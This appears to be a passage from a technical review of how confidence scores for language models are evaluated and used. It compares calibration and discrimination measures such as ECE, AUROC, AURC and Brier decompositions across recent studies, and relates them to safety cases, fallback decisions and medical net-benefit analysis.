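| System | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.500 | 0.1000 | 0.0948 | 0.0500 |
| B or C | 10% | 0.856 | 0.0286 | 0.0234 | 0.0180 |
| D | 10% | 0.744 | 0.0549 | 0.0497 | 0.0280 |
| B with 100 more errors | 20% | 0.924 | 0.0458 | 0.0244 | 0.0322 |

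The spoiled system has the best AUROC in the table, but AURC and AUGRC both rank it below B. AURC ranks it above D because it makes fewer errors at high confidence, while AUGRC ranks it below D because D makes half as many errors in total.

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for such a measure, including that it should respond to both accuracy and ranking and that improving either should always improve the result. They reject the Brier score here because it penalises miscalibration, which does not affect the accept-or-reject rule once the threshold has been set from test data. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of the datasets.

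The weight that AURC gives to confident errors suits a user who will accept only the most confident tenth of the outputs, since those errors are nearly all that matters to that user. But the weights come from dividing by coverage, not from how much harm the errors do. Traub and colleagues recommend averages over all thresholds for developing and comparing methods, and the accepted-error rate at a chosen threshold for a particular application. On that basis, a user who needs 95% coverage should prefer D, with an accepted-error rate of 5.4% against 8.3% for B, although B is better on all three averages.

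## Evidence from language models

An image classifier computes a probability for each class. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so researchers have to construct a confidence score for each answer. The method they choose affects how many distinct values the score takes and how well those values match success rates.

### Four ways to get a confidence score

One method uses *token probabilities*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For open-ended questions, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

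$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} .$$

This score can take any value between 0 and 1, but it tends to be close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, the last stage of training for most current models, which keeps raising the probability of whichever outputs earned slightly more reward. Learning to predict text doesn't have this effect, because its loss is the log score, a proper scoring rule.

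The experiment gives better evidence that supervised training improves calibration than that reinforcement learning harms it. Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning, had an average ECE of 0.163 and an AUROC of 0.806 on seven tasks. Supervised training, partly on the model's own correct answers, lowered the ECE to 0.034 and raised the AUROC to 0.879. More reinforcement learning also lowered the ECE, to 0.135, and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809.

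A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model a user can query. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tried this with three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The models mostly gave the same few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of the values were below 0.5.

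Researchers can use agreement among samples to measure a model's confidence without having it state a probability. They ask the same question $K$ times, and the confidence score is the share of answers that match the most common one. This score has at most $K$ possible values, and with two samples it is either 0.5 or 1. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a score of 1.

The last method is a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is correct. It has to be trained on answers that someone has already checked. A probe gives a continuous score, but that score may not match how often the answers are correct. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared several probe designs on the same model and found that some were persistently overconfident, while others ranked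 answers about as well and were much better calibrated.

When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, many answers tie, which can lower the AUROC. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B to state confidence in different formats. With their best training method, the AUROC on mathematics was 0.796 for "low", "medium" and "high", 0.841 for whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.863 for probabilities in steps of 0.01. Reducing the steps from 0.05 to 0.01 raised the AUROC by only 0.003.

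Averaging the agreement between a model's samples with its stated confidence can discriminate better than either measure alone. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models. On mathematics, with two samples per question, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.706, stated confidence 0.734, and the mean of the two measures 0.842. With eight samples, agreement alone reached only 0.794 and stated confidence alone 0.814. Ties probably explain part of the gain from combining them. Two samples often agree, and only stated confidence can then separate one such question from another. The best single measure also depends on the subject. On law questions, agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence.

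### Why stated numbers pile up

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) is meant to correct overconfidence. It gives the model a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome. This penalty is the Brier score, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is correct.

Wang and colleagues explain why this may work slowly. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the value $c_i$, let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating it, and let $J$ be the average reward over all the values it might state. The training signal for $c_i$ is then

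$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J) ,$$

so a value that the model rarely states gets a weak signal, however good it would be. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the model can state either 0.95 or 0.5. The expected Brier penalties are 0.3625 and 0.25, so 0.5 is the better choice. If the model states each value half of the time, the signal in favour of 0.5 is 0.028. If it states 0.5 only once in a hundred times, the signal is 0.0011, about 25 times weaker.

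When Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. After training, its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. On benchmarks, however, RLCR raised the average AUROC from the original model's 0.719 to 0.824 on mathematics, and from 0.657 to 0.694 on general questions. So the concentration of values limits what a calibration reward can do, but the reward can still improve how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

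The paper's own remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for correct answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The model is then trained on equal numbers of answers for each target value. With this preparation, RLCR had an ECE of 0.086 on mathematics instead of 0.145, and an AUROC of 0.863 instead of 0.824.

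Without the reinforcement learning, the preparation improved calibration but worsened discrimination on general questions, which it did not cover. The ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, and the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Measuring only calibration would have missed the loss of discrimination.

### Equal calibration errors, different orderings

Other experiments show much larger gaps between the two properties. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence, using simplified versions of several published methods. One of these, CoCA-lite, asks for the confidence before the model starts reasoning. Another, COREA-lite, asks after the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten confidence scores and averaged the results over 11 language models. These are some of the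 clearest contrasts, together with one from the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied:

| Study | Task | Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Mathematics (BigMathDigits) | CoCA-lite | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | CoCA-lite | 0.183 | 0.495 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | COREA-lite | 0.183 | 0.868 |
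| Xia and colleagues | General knowledge (PopQA) | Attention Score | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Xia and colleagues | General knowledge (PopQA) | Boosted Probability | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Forecasting questions | Probe | 0.044 | 0.756 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Forecasting questions | Stated number | 0.093 | 0.758 |

The CoCA-lite result on mathematics is close to a real example of score A. The model was right 82.8% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.828 would have had a Brier score of 0.142, and CoCA-lite's was 0.143. Another method in the same experiment had nearly the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797 and a Brier score of 0.115.

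On TriviaQA, CoCA-lite and COREA-lite had the same calibration error to three decimals, but COREA-lite's confidence scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones well, while CoCA-lite's did so no better than chance. CoCA-lite had a Brier score of 0.269, worse than the 0.235 it would have had if every answer's confidence equaled the model's overall accuracy. COREA-lite had a Brier score of 0.197, better than the 0.245 from the same kind of constant score, despite its poor calibration.

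Boosted Probability, which is based on token probabilities, and Attention Score, which is based on internal activations, differ even more. Boosted Probability has more than ten times the calibration error of Attention Score but is far better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Xia and colleagues also recalibrated the ordinary probability of the answer text with Platt scaling, fitted on training questions. On PopQA this lowered the ECE from 0.39 to 0.28 and left the AUROC at 0.84. On science questions it raised the ECE from 0.08 to 0.10 and again left the AUROC unchanged.

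The two forecasting scores are like B and C in the running example. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. The probe corrected this overconfidence but did not improve the ranking. With GLM-4.5-Air, a different model, a probe improved both calibration and ranking. Its ECE was 0.102, compared with 0.255 for stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691.

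On competition mathematics, the probe discriminated best but was not the best calibrated. For a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned to state calibrated confidence, the probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. The probe's ECE was 0.143, compared with 0.125 for the recalibrated stated confidence.

Low calibration error is also easier to achieve on tasks where the model makes few errors. A model that always states a confidence of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate. In an experiment by Finlay and colleagues, training with a reward for correct answers alone seems to have produced such a model. The 7B version was wrong on 21.1% of the mathematics problems, with an ECE of 0.211, a Brier score of 0.210 and an AUROC of 0.502. If it had stated the same confidence but been wrong on only 3% of the problems, its ECE would have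 been about 0.03.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts working or after it has answered. Finlay and colleagues argue that these are estimates of different things:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question}), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question, reasoning, answer}) .$$

Suppose a model gets a question right on 60% of its attempts. Before it reasons, the ideal confidence is 0.6 on every attempt. After it reasons, its confidence could be 0.9 on the 60% of attempts where the working went smoothly and 0.15 on the rest, which still averages 0.6. Both scores are calibrated, but only the later one separates attempts that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. The score before reasoning therefore has a grouping loss that the score after reasoning can avoid.

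CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence both before and after answering a question. It trains the first number to match the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second to match the outcome of the current attempt. For the 7B model on mathematics, the second number had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, both better than those of any method that used only one confidence estimate. On three other kinds of question, the 7B model raised its confidence by 5.0 percentage points on average after correct answers and lowered it by 3.6 points after wrong ones.

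To test whether the matching mattered, the researchers swapped the two training targets. On the other kinds of question, the swapped version always had a higher ECE. For example, the 30B model's ECE was 0.143 instead of 0.025 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On mathematics with the 7B model, the swapped version's ECE was slightly lower, at 0.024 instead of 0.028. The mathematics results are probably a little optimistic for all the methods, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which stage of training to report.

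CoCA-lite's near-constant confidence could result from a weak training signal, even if a model can estimate its chances beforehand. All attempts at a question share the same target, so when the model's stated confidence is similar on each attempt, the rewards are similar and the signal is weak. Finlay and colleagues found that the confidence stated beforehand then collapsed to a handful of values, unless they first trained it alone for a while.

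In forecasting, much of the information is present in the model before it starts reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes reading the model's activations at the end of the question already had an AUROC of about 0.76. When they made a larger forecasting model answer without reasoning, its confidence on each question hardly changed (the rank correlation with its confidence after reasoning was 0.90), and its accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points lower.

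A score that depends only on the question can have a high AUROC. This explains why a simulated score that Xia and colleagues label "constant", with an ECE of 0.01, has an AUROC of 0.83 rather than 0.5. The score is the same for every answer to a given question but varies between questions. Each simulated question has a difficulty $d$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each answer to it is correct with probability $1-d$. The score is $1-d$, so it is calibrated and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As shown earlier, such a score has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. It separates easy questions from hard ones but not right answers from wrong ones on the same question. Another score in the simulation is always 0.5, and its AUROC is 0.50.

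P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model answers. On PopQA it had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82. It would be useful for deciding which questions to send to a person. But it gives every answer to a question the same confidence, so it can't help choose the best of ten attempts. Xia and colleagues therefore propose also measuring how much a method's score changes when the meaning of the answer changes. For most of the methods they tested, the score changed very little.

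### Murphy's decomposition for forecasts of real events

Language models also forecast events directly, such as whether a candidate will win an election. The outcome is then whether the event happened, not whether an answer was correct. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no news or other context. They published Murphy's terms for only one, which they call Opus without saying which of two tested versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus it was:

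| Events resolved | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| From 30 June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The model's Brier score was 0.014 better on the later events than on the earlier ones, even though it may have read about the earlier events in its training data. But the uncertainty term fell by 0.018, because the later outcomes were less evenly balanced. The model's advantage over a constant forecast therefore shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022. Li and colleagues say that resolution fell and calibration improved. Both changes are plausible, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap for each term.

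On the later events, perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score only from 0.193 to about 0.181. Most of the remaining error comes from a lack of information, as it did in the weather and economic forecasts described earlier.

For the other models there are only Brier scores, which the researchers compare with the score of a constant forecast equal to the base rate:

| Model | Brier, later events | Constant forecast | Advantage |
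|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.018 |

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) splits the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on the same questions into a difference in resolution and a difference in reliability. Both terms are zero for the constant forecast, so each advantage in the table is a model's resolution minus its reliability term. Qwen2.5 7B did worse than the constant forecast because its reliability term was larger than its resolution. Its forecasts may still have contained useful information, as score C does despite also doing worse than a constant. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 0.024, but we can't tell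 from these figures whether its forecasts were more informative or only less exaggerated. The same is true of the small differences among the Claude models.

The paper also reports that a question's subject affected the Brier score more than the choice of model did. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sport. The uncertainty term can differ between subjects, which weakens this comparison.

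### How the training reward changes bias, information and noise

All strictly proper scoring rules reward forecasting the true probability. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether they are interchangeable as training rewards by training the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five rules. The questions came from news events, and the model received articles published before a cutoff date. For each question, training compared eight of the model's forecasts and reinforced those that scored above their average.

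The rules differ in which mistakes they penalise most. The Brier score gives equal weight to users with different costs, while the rules called Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) use other weights. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises probabilities near one half. The spherical score is another standard rule. On 965 new questions, the results were:

| Reward | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
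|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Log score | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical score | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |

The log score produced the best calibration and the Brier score produced the best ordering, but their Brier scores were almost equal. Beta(8,8) produced more than twice the calibration error of the log score but nearly the same AUROC.

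Turtel and colleagues also used the *bias-information-noise* (BIN) decomposition, another statistical model for explaining differences in Brier score. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is variation in the forecasts that is correlated with the outcomes, and noise is variation that isn't.

Murphy's decomposition has no separate term for noise, which affects both calibration and resolution. Suppose a fault in the running example switches score B's value, from 0.98 to 0.58 or the reverse, for a random tenth of the outputs in each group. The success rate becomes 96.9% for outputs now scored 0.98 and 70.3% for those now scored 0.58. The reliability term rises from 0 to 0.0040, the resolution term falls from 0.0256 to 0.0136, and the Brier score rises from 0.0644 to 0.0804. The BIN decomposition aims to attribute this kind of damage to noise.

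By this analysis, training with the Brier score helped mainly by adding information and did little to reduce noise. Training with the log score reduced noise more than any other reward did. Beta(2,8) corrected the most bias. The spherical score and Beta(8,8) increased noise, which offset part of their gains. Averaging several forecasts removes much of the noise but none of the shared bias, so someone who runs the model only once has more reason to prefer the log-trained version.

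The researchers trained the log and Brier versions three times, and the difference in their profiles persisted. They trained the other versions only once, and the profiles of the two beta versions depended on how the researchers combined the five forecasts for each question. The Beta(8,8) version wrote about seven times as much text per forecast as the spherical version, so the amount of reasoning may account for some of the differences between versions.

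### Which measure to report

Del and colleagues evaluate confidence by AUROC alone, partly because stated numbers are often on the wrong scale, which would dominate any measure of calibration. This is a good reason for studying how much information a score contains, since the scale can be corrected later with checked answers. It is a weaker reason for a system in use, because the right correction depends on the questions. Finlay and colleagues' 7B model, trained with RLCR, had an ECE of 0.092 on mathematics and 0.546 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which it answered only about 5% correctly. A correction fitted on the mathematics problems would not have fixed its calibration on SimpleQA.

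Their other reason is that agreement among a few samples is too coarse to read as a probability. But coarse scores can be calibrated, as score B is with only two values. Agreement values such as 0.5 and 1 may not match the success rates, but recalibration can fix that. Coarseness also lowers the AUROC by creating ties, so choosing the AUROC doesn't avoid the problem.

The argument for calibration is that people set thresholds on the confidence values they see. Xie and colleagues had a model look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. With the original Qwen3-4B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few confidence values fell between those thresholds. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the threshold gave real control over how often the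 model looked up documents.

A designer could get similar control from the original model by setting the share of questions to look up instead of a confidence cutoff, provided that the confidence values near 0 and 1 still differ in their later decimals. The supervised version also gained more accuracy per lookup, 0.43 percentage points for each percent of questions looked up, compared with 0.37 for the original at a similar lookup rate. Better calibration could explain this difference, but so could better discrimination, because the AUROC on these questions also rose from 0.829 to 0.908.

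Calibration error alone can also mislead. Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. On school mathematics problems, calibration improved, with the ECE falling from 0.069 to 0.047, but discrimination worsened, with the AUROC falling from 0.773 to 0.629. The model was right 93.8% of the time, so always reporting a confidence of 1 would have given an ECE of only 0.062.

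Finlay et al. and Wang et al. report both measures along with accuracy and the Brier score, for the reason score A illustrates. Accuracy and the Brier score can also be used to check whether a method beats giving every answer the same confidence, because accuracy determines the Brier score of a constant confidence set equal to it. On GPQA, CALIBER gave the 7B model the lowest ECE of any method, 0.093, but its Brier score was 0.246. The model was right 38.2% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.382 would have scored better, at 0.236. None of the methods beat a constant on those questions with the 7B model.

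## Which property a safety argument needs

A safety argument gives the reasons a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers call the argument and its evidence together a *safety case* or *assurance case*. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that what counts as safe enough is partly a social question, because it depends on which risks people accept.

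In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022), the developer's safety argument consists mainly of stated assumptions about where and how people will use the system, and guarantees about its outputs under those assumptions. Nobody can prove that a learned component meets its guarantees on every possible input, so the developer argues from tests and other evidence that it fails rarely enough.

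Confidence scores can come into such an argument in support of at least four different claims, and the claims don't need the same things:

| Claim | Calibration | Discrimination | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component errs at most $x$ often | Not needed | Not needed | Measured error rate |
| The system catches errors before they do harm | Not needed if test data set the threshold | Needed at the chosen threshold | Measured accepted-error rate |
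| The system weighs stated risk against cost | Needed near the decision threshold | Needed to gain anything over a fixed policy | The costs |
| The stated probability enters a larger risk calculation | Needed given whatever else the calculation uses | Not needed for its own sake | How the other parts fail |

### How often the component errs

The system in the running example is wrong 10% of the time whichever of its five confidence scores is used, because replacing score A with score B, or recalibrating score C, changes none of its outputs. The evidence for a claim that the system errs at most 12% of the time has to be a count of errors on a suitable sample.

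Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, express this claim as the probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random from the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Tests designed to find as many failures as possible help developers fix a system, but they don't estimate this probability. Dong and colleagues derive $x$ from a safety target for the whole system, working down to its components. Where no accepted target exists, they suggest requiring the system to be at least as safe as the conventional system or the person it replaces.

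Burton warns that nobody can perfectly describe the operational profile of something like automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. To support an error rate below $x$ with 95% confidence, a developer also needs to test about $3/x$ outputs and find no errors, which means 30 outputs for a limit of 10% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

A developer can use a score's average to estimate the error rate on new outputs without checking any of them, but only while the score stays calibrated, because the average then equals the share of correct outputs. In the earlier example of label shift, score B was no longer calibrated. Its average confidence was 0.843, giving an estimated error rate of about 16%, but the true rate was 30%.

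### Whether the system catches its errors

The second claim is about a monitor that stops bad outputs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides one template for a component that uses machine learning and another for a safety monitor in a system that contains such a component. Separating them makes sense because an accurate component can still have a monitor that misses most of its few errors.

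Suppose the developer claims that at most 3% of accepted outputs are wrong. With score B, the system can accept the 800 higher-confidence outputs, of which 2% are wrong, so the claim holds at 80% coverage. Score D can't meet this limit at any useful coverage, because 950 of its outputs have the same confidence and 5.4% of them are wrong.

With a 6% limit on the accepted-error rate, D passes at 95% coverage. B's rate at that coverage would be 8.3%, and B can accept only about 89% of the outputs before it exceeds the limit. The AUROC is 0.856 for B and 0.744 for D, whatever the limit. A rule requiring an AUROC of at least 0.8 would exclude D from a use where it is the better choice.

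The developer also has to state which total a percentage refers to. The 16 errors that B lets through are 2% of accepted outputs, 1.6% of all outputs and 16% of all errors. Burton evaluates run-time checks by their *diagnostic coverage*, the share of errors they detect, which is 84% for B and 49% for D. The claim that 98% of accepted outputs are correct is therefore much weaker than the claim that 98% of errors are caught, and only the first is true of B.

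B is also less certain to meet the 3% limit than its measured rate suggests. A system with a true accepted-error rate of exactly 3% would produce 16 or fewer errors in 800 outputs about one time in twenty. If the developer used those same outputs to choose the threshold, the measured rate is probably slightly too low, and a fresh sample would be better evidence.

Calibration doesn't help with this claim once the threshold is set from checked outputs, because C then does as well as B. It has a larger role in Burton's example of a pedestrian detector, which lists unreliable confidence values as one cause of wrong classifications, temperature scaling as the remedy, and the remaining error rate as one measure of success. Making the network less confident can reduce that error rate at a fixed threshold, because more outputs fall below the threshold and are rejected, but more correct outputs are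 rejected too. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, temperature scaling made almost no difference when they compared networks at equal coverage.

### Weighing risk against cost

Now suppose that the system has a fallback, such as a person who works out the answer independently. Using the fallback costs 1, and accepting a wrong output costs 8. If an output is correct with probability $p$, accepting it has an expected cost of $8(1-p)$. Accepting is at least as good as the fallback when

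$$8(1-p) \le 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p \ge 0.875 .$$

A user who applies this rule to the stated confidence gets these results:

| Score | Accepted | Errors accepted | Sent to fallback | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 800 |
| B | 800 | 16 | 200 | 328 |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 800 |
| C, recalibrated | 800 | 16 | 200 | 328 |
| D | 950 | 51 | 50 | 458 |
| E | 200 | 84 | 800 | 1,472 |

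A and C have the same total cost, 800, for different reasons. A's confidence values don't help the user choose which outputs to accept, while C's overconfidence leads the user to accept the 200 outputs that should go to the fallback. A user who trusts C's confidence values would expect a total cost of about 86, whereas a user of A would correctly expect 800. E's total cost is higher than the 1,000 that would result from sending every output to the fallback.

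*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* has a formula for the cost of miscalibration. A loss arises only where the stated confidence and the actual success rate lie on opposite sides of the threshold. With the costs above, the loss per output is then

$$8 \times \lvert \text{success rate} - 0.875 \rvert .$$

For C's outputs with confidence 0.95, this is $8 \times 0.295 = 2.36$, or 472 for all 200 of them, which is the whole difference between 800 and 328. C's outputs with confidence 0.999 are right 98% of the time, so they are also miscalibrated, but this does no harm because the user should accept them anyway.

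So the claim doesn't require good calibration in every group. A group with confidence 0.60 and a success rate of 80% is badly calibrated, but the user correctly rejects it. The user wrongly accepts a group with confidence 0.88 and a success rate of 87%, but loses only 0.04 per output. The dangerous case is a group that the user accepts and whose success rate is far below the threshold.

Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, argue that overconfidence is worse for safety than underconfidence, and propose a measure that penalises it more. Their example is a classifier that judges whether a plane can safely land. Penalising overconfidence more is reasonable if the aim is to limit accepted errors, since an underconfident system rejects more outputs. But underconfidence can have the higher cost. If B gave its 800 better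 outputs a confidence of 0.80 instead of 0.98, the user would send everything to the fallback at a cost of 1,000, which is more than the cost of C's overconfidence.

### Net benefit and the medical debate

Medical researchers have argued about the same question for years, because doctors use predicted risks to decide whom to treat. Their main tool for combining predictions with costs is *net benefit*. If a doctor treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least $t$, it is

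$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t} .$$

The threshold $t$ sets the weight $t/(1-t)$. A doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. A *decision curve* plots net benefit against $t$ for the model, for treating everyone and for treating no one. The Murphy curves that Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend are similar but apply to forecasts in general, and they plot the average loss at every cost ratio.

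The formula also applies to the fallback example. The event is an error, the treatment is the fallback, and the threshold is a 12.5% risk of error, so the weight is 1/7. Score B flags 84 errors and 116 correct outputs, for a net benefit of $0.084 - 0.116/7 = 0.067$. The net benefit is 0 for accepting everything and $0.1 - 0.9/7 = -0.029$ for sending everything to the fallback. Multiplying by 7,000 converts these figures back into savings compared with accepting everything, which are 472 for B and −200 for sending everything to the fallback.

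Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, translates net benefit into two conditions. A model beats treating no one if and only if the event rate among the people it flags is above $t$. It beats treating everyone if and only if the event rate among the people it doesn't flag is below $t$. Score B meets both conditions, with 42% errors among flagged outputs and 2% among the rest. E fails both, with 2% errors among flagged outputs and 42% among the rest.

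Hoessly also cites a proof that a calibrated model does no worse in expectation than the better of the two fixed policies, and shows that a model can avoid harm without being calibrated. Score A, for example, always does exactly as well as the better fixed policy.

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, avoids harm even though its estimates were too low overall. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 women for advanced surgery, of whom 414 (72%) had a malignant tumour, and did not flag 316, of whom 20 (6%) did. These rates are on the correct sides of the threshold. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, the model would spare 296 women with benign tumours an unnecessary operation and miss 20 malignant tumours. Counting each missed malignant tumour as nine unnecessary operations gives a net gain of 116 operations avoided. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX beat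 both fixed policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians from several countries considered reasonable.

Miscalibration can also do harm. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a model on data from a different US health survey than the one used to build it. In the tenth of people with the highest predicted risks, all above 50%, only 40–45% had diabetes. The paper reports a positive net benefit at thresholds between 10% and about 18% and a negative one above that, which it attributes to overestimation. By Hoessly's first condition, a negative net benefit at 20% means that fewer than 20% of the flagged people had diabetes, even though they include that top tenth. Both results can be true only if the model overestimated risk even more for many people in the middle of the range.

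Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUROC as a measure of discrimination against researchers who consider it misleading for rare diseases and want to replace it. But they add that no AUROC value guarantees that a model is useful, because the AUROC ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. They also show that classification accuracy can mislead. Recalibrating ADNEX improved every strictly proper measure, including the Brier score, but lowered accuracy at the 10% threshold. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, whereas choosing a 10% threshold assumes that a missed cancer is worse.

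The published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends that researchers report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease. Practice still lags behind these recommendations. According to *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, studies of models for diagnosing appendicitis in children rely mainly on the AUROC and seldom include decision curves.

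*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends decision curves, which plot net benefit, only where a predicted risk leads to a clearly specified action, and not for free text, open-ended dialogue or unrestricted use of tools over many steps. Choosing whether to accept an answer or send it to a fallback meets that condition, but a long series of actions by an AI agent usually doesn't, because the harm from one wrong step depends on what the agent does next.

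### Probabilities inside a larger calculation

Sometimes a confidence score goes directly to another program rather than to a person or a threshold. Rueß and Burton describe an automatic emergency brake that assigns confidence levels to the positions and movements of nearby objects and uses those levels to choose an action. Braking at the wrong moment can also cause an accident, so the program has to compare the risk of braking with the risk of not braking.

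A score can be calibrated overall and still give the wrong answer in such a calculation. Suppose that the 200 difficult outputs in the running example come from fog and the other 800 from clear weather. A second sensor checks the outputs. It misses 20% of errors in fog and 1.25% in clear weather, which averages 5% over all 1,000 outputs. An engineer who uses score A takes the risk of error to be 0.10 throughout and calculates the number of errors that get past both:

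$$200 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 + 800 \times 0.10 \times 0.0125 = 5 .$$

But 84 of the errors occur in fog and only 16 in clear weather, so the correct figure is

$$84 \times 0.20 + 16 \times 0.0125 = 17 .$$

The engineer's estimate is too low by a factor of 3.4, although score A has a calibration error of zero. This happens because the rest of the calculation uses the weather, and the score is not calibrated given the weather.

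To state the requirement exactly, write $S$ for the confidence, $Y$ for the outcome and $Z$ for the information that the rest of the calculation uses. The score must satisfy

$$P(\text{correct} \mid S = p,\ Z = z) = p$$

for every combination of $p$ and $z$ that occurs. Then, for any function $h$, such as the second sensor's miss rate in each kind of weather,

$$E[(1-S)\,h(Z)] = E[(1-Y)\,h(Z)] ,$$

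because the average of $1-Y$ over outputs with the same $S$ and $Z$ is $1-S$. Score B meets the requirement here and gives the correct total of 17. The calculation also assumes that, in any given weather, the sensor is no more likely to fail when the component is wrong. No property of the confidence score can guarantee that.

A safety argument needs discrimination only where calibration requires it. If the second sensor missed 5% of errors in all weather, score A would be good enough, since $1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 5$ would be correct. But if the calculation uses the weather and the error rate varies with the weather, a score that is calibrated in each kind of weather has to differ from one kind to another.

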